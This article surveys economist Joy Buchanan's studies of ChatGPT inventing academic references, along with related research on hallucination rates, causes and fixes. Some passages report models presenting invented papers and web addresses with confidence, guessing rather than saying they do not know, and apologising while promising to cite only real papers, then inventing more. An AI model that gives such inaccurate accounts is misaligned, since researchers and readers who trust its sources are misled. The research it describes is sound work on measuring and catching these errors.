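# Joy Buchanan on Using Large Language Models in Research, Writing and Teaching

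## Who is Joy Buchanan, and what went wrong when she asked ChatGPT for sources?

Joy Buchanan is an American economist who has tested large language models since January 2023, first as a source of academic references and more recently as subjects of economic experiments. She is an associate professor in the Brock School of Business at Samford University in Birmingham, Alabama, where she teaches data analytics and economics. She studied economics and screenwriting at Chapman University in California and earned a doctorate at George Mason University, then moved from there to Samford in 2017 (Kennedy 2017). Her field is experimental economics, in which researchers record the decisions people make under controlled conditions, usually for real money. Her entry in RePEc, an index of economics research, is titled *Joy A. Buchanan* and lists experiments on auctions, intellectual property and wage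 cuts in a recession. She and several others started the group blog Economist Writing Every Day in August 2020, as she recalls in *Tenure Reflections from Joy* (2023), and she posts there about once a week.

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces an answer by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chat service that runs on such models. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, without intent to deceive. Buchanan's best-known work on AI is about one kind of hallucination, the nonexistent citation, which refers to a paper, book or article that nobody published. Giving the wrong author or year for a real work is a different error, as is citing a real work for a claim it doesn't contain.

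### The January 2023 post

Within two months of ChatGPT's release, Buchanan and a graduate student, Will Hickman, asked it for literature summaries, a task many researchers would gladly delegate. They used a model that Buchanan later called GPT3. *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist* (Buchanan and Hickman, 2023) goes through the results one question at a time.

They first asked ChatGPT how experimental economists measure people's attitudes to risk, a topic close to Buchanan's own research. They thought the prose was decent, but of the four references they discuss, only Busemeyer and Townsend (1993) appeared to be both real and relevant. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) is a real paper, but it is not about measuring attitudes to risk.

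ChatGPT had garbled the other two. "Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large" is a real title, but Buchanan and Hickman pointed out that John Pratt published it in 1964. ChatGPT also attributed "An Experimental Investigation of Competitive Market Behavior" to Charlie Plott. They took this to be Vernon Smith's "An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior", which has nothing to do with measuring risk attitudes. No paper has the exact title ChatGPT gave, but anyone who knows the field can recognize Smith's paper, so whether the citation counts as nonexistent depends on how strictly one matches titles.

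ChatGPT did much better on a question about behavioural economics. It correctly cited Kahneman and Tversky's "Prospect Theory" and Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge*, two of the most famous works in the field.

The worst result came from a narrow question about whether an asset's perishability affects price bubbles in laboratory markets. (A bubble is a rise in price well above what the asset is worth to hold.) The answer was coherent, but its conclusions did not match what theory predicts, and neither of the two papers it cited exists. Buchanan and Hickman pointed this out and asked why ChatGPT had not kept to real papers. The reply contained an apology, a promise to use only existing papers, and a new summary with two more nonexistent citations. They never got a clear explanation.

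Three questions are too few to show how often ChatGPT invents references, and the post does not give a rate. Buchanan measured it in a later study with Stephen Hill and Olga Shapoval. The examples do show that ChatGPT can present correct and invented references in the same confident format, sometimes in the same answer. Buchanan and Hickman thought this mixture made matters worse, because a reader who checks one reference and finds it correct learns little about the next. They also asked when the answers are good and when they are garbage, a question Buchanan pursues in the rest of her work on citations.

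### Why a text predictor writes a plausible reference

An early reader of the post found this odd, and commented that surely someone would have programmed the software to draw only on actual research. Another reader, William Tunstall-Pedoe, replied that the software generates the references in the same way as the paragraphs above them. Buchanan refers people who want a fuller explanation to Wolfram (2023), *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*.

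Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, describes ChatGPT as always trying to produce a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far, meaning what one would expect a person to write next after seeing billions of web pages. Given an unfinished sentence, the model produces a ranked list of possible next words with a probability for each. It picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again from the longer text. (Strictly it adds a token, which may be only part of a word.)

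The probabilities cannot come from counting. English has about 40,000 common words, which make 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion possible triples, and people have not written nearly enough text for us to count how often each one occurs. An LLM therefore estimates how likely a sequence is, even when that sequence appears nowhere in its training text. This allows it to write new sentences, including new titles.

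Buchanan has since worked through the formal version of this step herself. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the risk attitudes of twelve LLMs, and their method starts from the standard rule by which a model turns its internal scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the model chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top token approaches 100%. Wolfram reports that always choosing the top word produces flat, repetitive prose, and that a temperature of about 0.8 works best for essays,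 though nobody can derive this from theory.

If the text so far is a summary of research on experimental markets and a reference belongs next, the likely continuation is the surnames of people who run market experiments, then a year from the right period, then a title. After "An Experimental", both "Study" and "Investigation" are ordinary words. Each piece is likely given the pieces before it, and the program never looks anything up in a catalogue. The result is Smith's paper with one word of the title changed and Plott's name on it. This is a reconstruction, since nobody inspected ChatGPT's workings on that question, but it fits the mistake. It also explains the apology. An apology and a promise are very likely text after a complaint about false references, but neither gives the program a way to check the next reference.

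The same procedure gets "Prospect Theory" right because so many documents cite it correctly. Buchanan's *How ChatGPT works from geography and Stephen Wolfram* (2024) explains that the model mimics those documents and makes things up where few exist. In spring 2023, she had reasoned the same way about Jonathan Swift, who wrote enough to give GPT-4 plenty of examples to learn from.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), Junichiro Niimi tested that idea directly on a later model, GPT-4.1, without web access. Niimi asked it for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics and looked up all 100 references. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). The model began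 to shift from invention to recall at around 90 citations, and near-perfect references clustered above about 1,200.

That upper threshold describes only a tendency. The model gave the wrong year and journal for one paper in Niimi's sample that had more than 12,000 citations. As papers became better known, the model's accuracy improved earliest for titles and first authors, while its accuracy on the year hardly depended on fame. Niimi also found that the model blended famous works together. The computer scientist Ian Goodfellow is lead author of two papers with almost the same title, and the model produced a third, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which does not exist. The Smith and Plott reference, from economics and two years earlier, looks like the same kind of error.

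Next-word prediction may not fully explain these errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that people also produce one word at a time, and their mathematical argument does not depend on models doing so. They show that a model's rate of false output must be roughly at least twice its error rate on the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model cannot judge them reliably unless they appeared in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, a model that has completed only its first stage of training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The details of an obscure paper are similar, because the topic of perishable assets does not reveal who wrote about it or in what year.

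A model could still answer that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know." A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance would. When the researchers asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

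Developers do train models to decline when they lack an answer, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this can fail. In Anthropic's model, Claude, a mechanism produces a statement of insufficient information by default, but signs of a familiar name or subject switch it off. This can happen even when the model lacks the answer, and it then gives a plausible one instead. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for instance, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. These findings concern one later model and may not describe the ChatGPT of January 2023. They do suggest that the risk of a made-up answer is greatest when a model has only partial knowledge of a subject, as with a narrow question inside a well-known field, such as perishable assets within experimental economics.

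### Three wrong mountains

Buchanan's other recommended resource, *GPT4GEO* (Roberts, Das and colleagues, 2023), is valuable to her partly because it has nothing to do with citations. It examines what GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the January post, had learned about geography without internet access. GPT-4's mean relative error on countries' populations was 3.61%, with much larger errors for less populous countries. Buchanan saw the same pattern as in her citations, that the models' answers are worse on subjects people have written less about.

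Some of that pattern may be arithmetic, because a miscount of 10,000 people is a large relative error for a tiny country and a negligible one for India. Another test in the study avoids this problem by measuring error in kilometres. When Roberts and colleagues asked for the coordinates of towns and cities, the errors were also larger for smaller settlements, and the worst answer was off by 4,000 kilometres.

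Buchanan's favorite picture shows the Alps. The researchers drew three straight lines across the mountains and northern Italy, asked GPT-4 for the elevation at ten evenly spaced points along each, and repeated every prompt three times. When plotted against the true terrain, the answers have roughly the right outline but the wrong heights, and they vary between repetitions. Buchanan wrote that ChatGPT "threw out three different wrong mountains," and added that work of this quality is often good enough, depending on the task.

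A week later, while preparing a talk for her local Rotary Club, she began to doubt her own explanation. She remembered that the model is designed to sometimes pass over the top-ranked word, and wondered whether GPT-4 had the right elevations but random sampling was scattering its answers. Buchanan's *Does GPT-4 Know How High the Alps Are?* (2024) prints the replies of two people she consulted. Lenny Bogdonoff answered "Not quite" and said that there is some randomness, but the model was probably failing to use the details in the prompt. He also blamed weaknesses in GPT-4's handling of images, which cannot be the cause here, since Roberts and colleagues gave the model only text. Gavin Leech explained temperature, said that later training discourages the public version from deliberately making things up, and warned that a single error usually can't be diagnosed. Buchanan decided she could tell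 the Rotary Club that GPT was "wrong" and not "intentionally creative".

The geography study supports her. Roberts and colleagues ran all their tests on default settings, and when they asked GPT-4 for the heights of the 300 tallest mountains, its mean error was 0.07%. Sampling evidently does little damage to a number the model has learned well, because nearly all the probability is on the right answer. For an unnamed point on an Alpine slope, the probability is spread over many figures, and each run draws a different one. Sampling made the three profiles differ, but only because GPT-4 had not learned the elevations well. At a temperature of zero, it would have given the same profile each time, but there is no reason to expect that profile to be accurate.

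Her other complaint, that the model gives wrong elevations "instead of stating that it does not know", is less fair as a criticism of this experiment, because the prompt asked for a rough estimate and told GPT-4 to reply with numbers only.

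## How often were the citations fake, and did newer models do better?

To measure how often the citations were fake, Buchanan needed questions she hadn't chosen for their bad answers. She and Olga Shapoval based their questions on the Journal of Economic Literature (JEL) categories, the lettered codes economists use to classify papers by subject. They wrote three increasingly specific prompts for each category. The scheme has twenty letters, so there were about sixty prompts.

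Buchanan's *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023) gives an example prompt from each level. At level 1, ChatGPT had to provide "a summary of work in JEL category A" in fewer than ten sentences. Level 2 prompts named a well-known topic within a category. For Q (agricultural and environmental economics), ChatGPT had to "summarize the work related to the Technological Change in developing countries in economics". Level 3 prompts were narrower still. For L (industrial organization), ChatGPT had to "explain the change in the car industry with the rising supply of electric vehicles". In all three examples it also had to cite published papers, and at level 3 it had to list each paper's author, year and journal.

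Buchanan's main figure is the percentage of references that are to works that do not exist. Her summaries omit the number of references she checked and how she counted near misses, such as the garbled Smith title of January 2023. How near misses are counted can change the rate a great deal. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, Erdem, Hassett and Egriboyun (2024) asked GPT-4o for ten references on each of fifteen finance topics. The hallucination rate was 20.0% when they counted any reference with a wrong title, author, journal or year as hallucinated, but 10.8% when they scored each of the same 150 references by the fraction of those four details that was wrong.

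### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

By June 2023, Buchanan and Shapoval had found that more than 30% of the references from GPT-3.5, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, did not exist. The Wall Street Journal covered the finding. Stephen Hill then joined them, and several months later they ran the same prompts through GPT-4, which was available to paying customers. Over 20% of its references did not exist.

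Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, call the rate "only slightly reduced". That undersells it a little, since a fall from just over 30% to just over 20% removes about a third of the fakes. With some sixty prompts, though, part of the difference could be luck. A healthcare test by Chen and Chen (2023), which Erdem and colleagues summarize, found a much steeper fall, from 98.1% for GPT-3.5 to 20.6% for GPT-4, when any wrong detail counted as a failure. (It also means that Buchanan's team was not alone in putting numbers on the problem in 2023, as she believed at the time.)

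The averages don't show the large difference between easy and hard questions. In *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, Buchanan reports that fewer than 90% of references were real at every level, and that only 57% of GPT-4's references were real at level 3. At that rate, a list of ten references contains 10 × 0.43 = 4.3 fakes on average. If each reference were an independent draw, the chance that all ten were real would be 0.57¹⁰, or less than 0.5%. A reader who checked three at random would still find all three real about 19% of the time, and might wrongly trust the other seven.

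Buchanan attributes the drop to thin training data on niche topics, and the studies of geography and computer science references also suggest this. But some of the drop may come from two other features of her level 3 prompts. The electric car question concerns a recent development, and recent topics may be harder. In the test by Erdem and colleagues, GPT-4o failed on 30.0% of references for newer finance topics and 11.3% for older ones, although with so few topics that gap could be chance (p = 0.14). The level 3 example also had stricter requirements for the format of the references.

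She has also acknowledged a more favorable reading of the same data. In *How ChatGPT works from geography and Stephen Wolfram*, she wrote that more than half of the content was good and that ChatGPT produced correct sentences on many points.

### Adding a search engine

An informal trial in April 2023 gave Buchanan reason to think that web search would solve the problem of fake citations. In her post *Comparing ChatGPT and Bing for a research literature review in April 2023*, she asked both services the same literature question. The March 23 version of ChatGPT credited the economist John Duffy with a paper that did not exist, as Buchanan confirmed from his list of publications for that year. Bing linked to a real and useful paper, though not the one she had in mind, Duffy's "Experimental macroeconomics" (2010). She concluded that a smart search engine served her purposes better than a program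 that hallucinates.

A systematic test two years later gave a different result from that single question. In April 2025, her team put the JEL prompts to GPT-4o with web search, which let the model look things up as it answered. Buchanan's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) reports that at least a third of the model's references were not real. The model also used weak sources such as Investopedia, a financial education website, although the prompt had asked for published papers, and it cited some of these web sources incorrectly.

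| Tested | Model | Web search | References that did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2023 | GPT-3.5 | No | Over 30% |
| Later in 2023 | GPT-4 | No | Over 20% (43% at level 3) |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | Yes | At least one third |

The comparison is not strict enough to establish that GPT-4o with search was worse than GPT-4 without it, though the last column of the table seems to show this. Buchanan describes the prompts as the same, but the wording she quotes from 2025 asks for a separate list with author, year and journal, which only the level 3 example did in 2023. A model with search also cites web pages, so the team had to judge a kind of source that rarely came up before. The abstract of the published 2025 study mentions a "hierarchical citation validation framework", a term that does not appear in the summaries of the earlier work. It also reports that web-enabled models improved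 on their predecessors. The safe conclusion is that search did not get rid of fake references.

A model with a search engine can still invent a source, because it may search and then write the reference from memory. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found signs of this in the web addresses that models cite. They tested whether each address worked, then looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy means that the page once existed. If there was no copy, they classed the address as hallucinated, although the archive will have missed some real pages.

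A search version of GPT-4o gave dead addresses 8.8% of the time, and none of these had an archived copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was similar, at 8.5%, but most of its dead pages had once existed. Genuine search results should include a few pages that have since gone offline, so their absence suggests that GPT-4o was making up some addresses. Rao and colleagues could not confirm this without access to OpenAI's system.

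### "Hallucination as a User Error"

Soon after the 2025 working paper appeared, a reader on Twitter objected that it had tested only GPT-4o, "a bad enough model that i almost never use it". Buchanan's response, *Hallucination as a User Error*, predicts a cultural shift rather than defending the choice of model. She expects people to blame hallucinations on the user, who should have used a better model, written a better prompt, or known not to give an LLM the task at all. On the last point, she writes that it had been common knowledge for two years that general models hallucinate citations, and that an LLM is "telling you what literature ought to exist as opposed to what does exist". She is half joking about the blame, and remarks that people always look for someone to blame, but her claims about the three faults can be tested.

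Buchanan's team included three more systems in the study it published in the *Southern Economic Journal* in 2026: GPT-4o without search, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, and GPT-5.1 with search. Her announcement, *Paper Published on Persistent LLM Hallucinations* (2026), gives no rate for each model, but it reports that even an advanced web-enabled model produced nonexistent citations and that a significant number of references were still made up. This answers the objection that only GPT-4o was at fault, though it doesn't show how much better GPT-5.1 was. The team also released an online tool that lets other researchers run the JEL prompts on a model of their choice.

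**A better model.** Choosing well does help. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, without web search, and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. The share that failed ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. (These rates are somewhat high, because a follow-up search found that 8 of 75 references classed as hallucinated were real.)

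But newer models did not always do better. GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini, at 45.3%, while Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5, at 48.8%. Results for legal citations were similarly uneven. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free ChatGPT. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than the early GPT-4o models.

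More elaborate products are not reliably safer either. Rao and colleagues found that deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, hallucinated a pooled 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. Google's agent, at 13.3%, accounts for all of the difference. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, less than the average for ordinary models.

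The charge about a better prompt is the weakest of the three, at least if "better" means more exact. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3, write 36 academic documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Looser prompts led to fewer fabricated citations but more unsupported claims, so relaxing the requirements may only replace one error with another that is harder to check.

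In a larger experiment, *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) put 144 research questions to four models without search and varied the instructions. When the prompt simply asked for five references, they could confirm 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's and 23.5% of GPT-4o's. When it asked for papers from a recent range of years, those figures fell to 11.9% and 1.9%. Almost every reference had a date within the range, so the lists would look compliant to anyone who did not search for the papers. Asking instead for a survey organized by approach, with eight references, raised Claude Sonnet's figure to 47.5% and made no significant difference to GPT-4o's.

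Naser found the same weakness with gentler wording. In the prompts that varied the request, 74.1% of references failed when the models had to give "recent and influential" work, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models did worse on recent work. This is a problem for researchers because they need recent papers for a literature review and can usually name the classics without help.

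GPT-4o's results also varied too much between studies to give the model a single rate. In finance, 20% of its references failed Erdem and colleagues' check. Zhao and colleagues found no plausible match for 28.1% of its references under the plain prompt and left another 48.4% unresolved. Nearly half of such unresolved cases proved to be fabricated in a hand check, which suggests that roughly half of GPT-4o's references in that study were fake. Buchanan's figure for GPT-4o with search, at least a third, falls between the two.

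Buchanan's argument is strongest on choosing the right task. When Naser put the same topics to the models without asking for references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. The fakes appear when someone asks for references. They also become rare when the user already knows which paper is needed and wants only its details. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for BibTeX entries, the structured records that reference software reads. All three models had web search.

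Only 1.8% of the details in those entries were fabricated, but another 10.1% were missing, and others were partly wrong or belonged to a different paper. Just 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. The models got 92.7% of details right for famous papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Even with search, they did better on famous papers, as Niimi had found for a model without it. Gemini did best on the recent papers, with 83.4% of details right, while GPT-5 and Claude were both below 60%. The study didn't measure how often the models would invent a paper, because the researchers supplied the papers, but it does show that a model can give an unusable reference for a real one.

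Blaming users for choosing the wrong task was fair in 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT could not look anything up. It is less fair now that asking for sources is an intended use of these products. Rao and colleagues point out that every major provider offers a mode that produces long reports with citations, and that users treat those citations as evidence.

### The forecasts

Buchanan has repeatedly expected fake citations to disappear soon. In April 2023 she thought the problem would go away "any day". In June she wrote that a fix was "very possible" before long and that her paper could serve as a benchmark of progress. When she announced the GPT-4 results, she expected a quick solution because the errors were so brazen and easy to catch. In autumn 2026, with a new paper showing that the fakes persisted, she again wrote that this particular problem would go away soon.

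Buchanan was wrong about the timing but right that fake references are easy to catch. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests whether a web address works and whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. When three models used it to correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't settle every case, because some sites block automated visitors. It also needs a capable model, because the small GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. Even a working link doesn't prove that the page supports the claim.

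Checking citations against a proper database also works. Liu and colleagues inserted false citations into real legal briefs and had GPT-5 search for them with access to legal databases and the web. It caught every nonexistent case but only 18.2% of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. In April 2023, Buchanan had speculated that the ultimate solution might be an AI that checks facts faster than human editors can, and something close to that already exists for invented citations. But she misjudged how soon companies would make such checks routine. Liu and colleagues were still urging them to build verification into their free products.

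She also predicted that hallucination in general would outlast the fake references. Nobody can settle that while the fake references persist, but the systems Davis and Mahmoud tested in 2026 also made unsupported claims, more often when the prompt set no citation requirements. She added that even if models came to make fewer errors than people, the errors would be of a different kind, since a human research assistant would not cite a paper that does not exist. Court records support this. Liu and colleagues describe hallucinated citations as exceedingly rare before generative AI, and the errors GPT-5 found in briefs from before that time were typing mistakes, such as a volume number of 216 instead of 276.

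## Which research and writing tasks does Buchanan give to a language model?

Buchanan has kept using language models despite her results, though for a long time she used them only a little. In autumn 2023, in *Video for new ChatGPT users*, she wrote that she had used GPT-3.5 a few times that week for routine work and was not a heavy user. She still urged readers who had never tried it to start. She mentions the tasks she delegates mostly in posts about other subjects, so readers have to piece together how she divides the work.

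### Code

Buchanan's clearest success is with code. In *Do I Trust Claude 3.5 Sonnet?* (June 29, 2024), she describes paying for a model for the first time, although she knew economists who had paid for ChatGPT since 2023. She had opened a free Claude account while revising a paper, and subscribed for $20 a month when the free allowance ran out before she finished. Claude wrote code in R, a programming language for statistics, and Buchanan ran it to update the paper's graphs. She used to write such code herself, with help from internet searches.

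Technology executives were talking about making programmers ten times as productive. Buchanan asked whether this had happened to her and answered, "Maybe I've been 2x-ed." This was a first impression, because she had opened the account the day before and had not timed anything.

Updating a graph was a sensible task for Buchanan to delegate because she had the data, knew roughly what the graph should look like, and could run the code at once to see whether it failed. But code that runs can still drop some observations without warning and produce a good-looking graph. Buchanan wrote that she trusted Claude with work tasks but still had to fact-check "when applicable", and she did not explain how she checked the code.

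By 2026 some researchers were delegating much more. Marginal Revolution's *Andy Hall advice on AI and economic research* (2026) quotes Hall, a Stanford professor, on an experiment that used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs by itself, to extend old papers. In about 45 minutes the agent made a plan, collected data from the web, ran regressions, made tables and figures, and wrote a memo on the findings. It also made mistakes, and Hall has seen many more since, but he considers such tools essential for empirical work and notes that human researchers aren't perfect either.

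Most social scientists had not gone that far. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 of them in February and March and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, so it has an interest in the subject. Buchanan's 2024 arrangement, in which the model writes the code and the researcher runs it, belongs with the more cautious majority.

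### Drafts and summaries

Buchanan has also used models to write drafts, and her research sometimes guides her choice of topic. In *ChatGPT on Advent*, from December 2023, she asked ChatGPT for an Advent Bible study with most of the readings from the Book of Job. She reasoned that religious traditions have produced a great deal of text for a model to learn from, and her citation study suggests that answers on such topics should be reliable.

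In the same post, she concedes that more than half of the content in that study was good. The rates she has reported cover only references, so her verdict on the surrounding prose is her own judgment. In June 2024, she wrote in *Latest from Leopold on AGI* that her talks often present the fake references but end with evidence of how good ChatGPT can be, so that people leave with the right idea of where the technology is heading.

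Whether "more than half" is good enough depends on how easily the author can spot the rest. An author who wants ideas for a Bible study can throw away the weak ones. That is harder when the author can't tell which parts are weak, as Buchanan couldn't in summer 2024, when she had ChatGPT help write a summary for *Is the Universe Legible to Intelligence?* of why general relativity and quantum mechanics are inconsistent. She told readers that if it contained an error, "I'm not qualified to notice."

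The summary is mostly standard, but it is imprecise in at least one place. It contrasts the continuous spacetime of relativity with the "discrete probabilities" of quantum mechanics, although in ordinary quantum mechanics a particle's position is a continuous quantity. The slip matters little in a blog post, and Buchanan had warned her readers. But a warning doesn't replace checking the summary, and most readers of an economics blog are no better able than she was to notice the slip.

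### Literature search and original writing

In April 2023, Buchanan preferred Bing to ChatGPT and argued that a good search engine directs people to experts without claiming to know the answer itself. If someone asks whether a broken "fiddlewhat" can be repaired, for example, it sends them to the blog of the world expert on fiddlewhats. She saw no reason why ChatGPT should know more than an expert in a subfield of economics.

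That distinction was clear in 2023, but it no longer held once models could search the web themselves. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* concluded that even with web search, AI could not write economists' papers with proper attribution. Buchanan ended that post with a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that he would not buy a robot butler to hold a baby if it held on to things 60% of the time.

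Buchanan has been least willing to recommend a model for original scientific writing. Early in 2024, in *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, she called ChatGPT great for some of the inputs to research but less helpful for the writing. She quoted the economics blogger Noah Smith, who would not write with GPT-4 because even a few fake facts might get in. A paper makes many factual claims under the author's name, so the author has to check each one, which can use up the time the model saved.

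### Do models make a different kind of error?

Buchanan argues that a human research assistant would not cite a nonexistent paper, and she applies the same reasoning to medicine. She expects AI doctors to make errors that no human doctor would, so she thinks people should look out for those errors specifically.

Buchanan explains why editors miss them in *GPT showing off on Conversations with Tyler*, from spring 2023. Text that sounds serious was usually written by a serious and thoughtful person, so editors have learned to treat the style as a sign of care. A model can produce the style without the care, so an editor has to check things that would be safe to assume about a colleague's work, starting with whether the cited paper exists.

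*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, makes a similar distinction. It argues that models lack both intent and the awareness to recognize or prevent a hallucination. The claim about awareness may be too strong, since Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude for declining to answer, though that mechanism fails in the cases that worry Buchanan.

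Models make all the ordinary citation mistakes that people make, but only models seem to invent a whole paper by accident. A person can invent one deliberately, but that is fraud, which is a different problem for an employer than an assistant's carelessness.

People can, however, pass on a made-up reference without knowing it. Mike Makowsky, an economist who writes for the same blog, describes a case in *The actual AI problem in academic economics* (2026). A journal rejected a paper he had written with three others after a referee apparently used ChatGPT to review it. A garbled version of the paper, with three of its four authors replaced by other economists, then appeared as a reference in other people's work. Makowsky does not say whether everyone who cited it got it from a model or some copied it from each other. If any of them copied it, they made the ordinary human mistake of citing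 a paper they had not read.

Buchanan's claim that a human assistant would not cite nonexistent papers was safer in early 2024 than it is now. It is still true that language models, rather than human assistants, invent these citations. But fake citations are now a less reliable test of who wrote a given document, and some institutions use them as one.

On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced penalties for authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv, the repository where researchers post papers before peer review. The penalties apply when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked output, such as fake references. Dietterich, quoted by 404 Media, reasoned that such evidence makes the rest of the paper untrustworthy. All the listed authors are barred from submitting for a year, and after that arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted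 them.

Buchanan has counted fake citations for three years, but her response to arXiv's rule, *arXiv will ban authors who submit papers with LLM mistakes* (2026), is ambivalent. She cites her own 2024 paper as early evidence that fake citations are a mark of AI-written work. She also points out that the second penalty amounts to a lifetime ban on using arXiv for preprints, and that someone like her would worry about letting one error slip through. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, replied to such complaints that the rejected submissions are often egregious and that the penalty is largely meant to stop repeated attempts. His reply is reassuring about how arXiv intends to use the rule, but a careful author who copied a fake reference from someone else's bibliography would still have to rely on the moderators to distinguish that mistake from an egregious one.

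### The warning about later models

Copied references are part of a larger worry in that spring 2023 post. Buchanan feared that people would write with GPT-4, skip the fact-checking, and not admit to using it. Nobody would then know which texts needed extra scrutiny, and the next models would train on the errors in them. Her June 2023 working paper repeated the warning, which fellow blogger Scott Buchanan summarized as a "vicious spiral".

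The first half of this has happened. A 2026 audit checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. Nonexistent references rose sharply after LLMs came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. They were more common in fields that adopted AI quickly and in papers with wording that suggested AI assistance, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

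The fakes are numerous but make up a small share of all references. The 111 million references cover several years, and even if only a tenth of them dated from 2025, the fakes would be about 1.3% of that year's total. Models in Buchanan's tests invented between a fifth and a third of their references, or more, so most authors must be getting their references elsewhere or removing the fakes before they post. The fakes were also spread thinly over many papers, so a reader can't avoid them by ignoring a few bad papers.

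The audit also found that the fake references disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent, which Buchanan had not predicted.

There is much less evidence that these errors make later models worse. To test this directly, researchers could take fake references that appeared in papers before a model's training ended and check whether the model reproduces them more often than comparable fakes that never appeared. None of the studies of citation accuracy discussed so far did this. Their results also show no steady decline in accuracy from one generation of models to the next, though developers change so much between generations that those changes could hide a modest effect.

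Makowsky's case doesn't settle the question. He guesses that ChatGPT absorbed his paper when the referee uploaded it, but he told a commenter that a preprint was already online, so the model could have got the paper from there instead. Economist Writing Every Day's *Top EWED Posts of 2026* (2026), apparently by Buchanan, reports that some of the blog's visitors arrive from ChatGPT and Claude, and takes this as a reason to think that ChatGPT reads the blog. These links may come from a live search, however, so they are weak evidence about training.

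The spiral may be weak for any particular fake reference. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 began to recall real papers only at around 90 citations, far more than a fake that appears in five bibliographies would have. A false claim repeated on thousands of web pages is a more plausible danger. Search may also matter more than training, because a model that finds a fake in a published bibliography could repeat it the same day.

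### Her practice in 2026

On August 22, 2026, Buchanan published a blog post written mostly by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In spring 2024 she had joked that artificial general intelligence would probably be able to write her blog posts before it could do her chores. *Journal Crisis at Games and Economic Behavior* is about an economics journal whose seven editors all resigned after its publisher, Elsevier, declined to renew the chief editor's contract. Buchanan chose Grok because economists were discussing the affair on X, and she told readers that she didn't know how much those discussions had influenced its answers. She included her prompts and kept Grok's links so readers could follow them to the editor's own statement, which is similar to what she had liked about Bing.

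A month later she used Claude to help prepare a talk for internal auditors about her work with Foster on models' attitudes to risk. *Who owns model risk?* says that Claude understood audit procedures better than she did. Claude helped her write a poll question about who should own the risk appetite built into an AI model, and the 36 auditors split over the four answers. Claude also helped interpret the result, and Buchanan left its em dashes in to show this.

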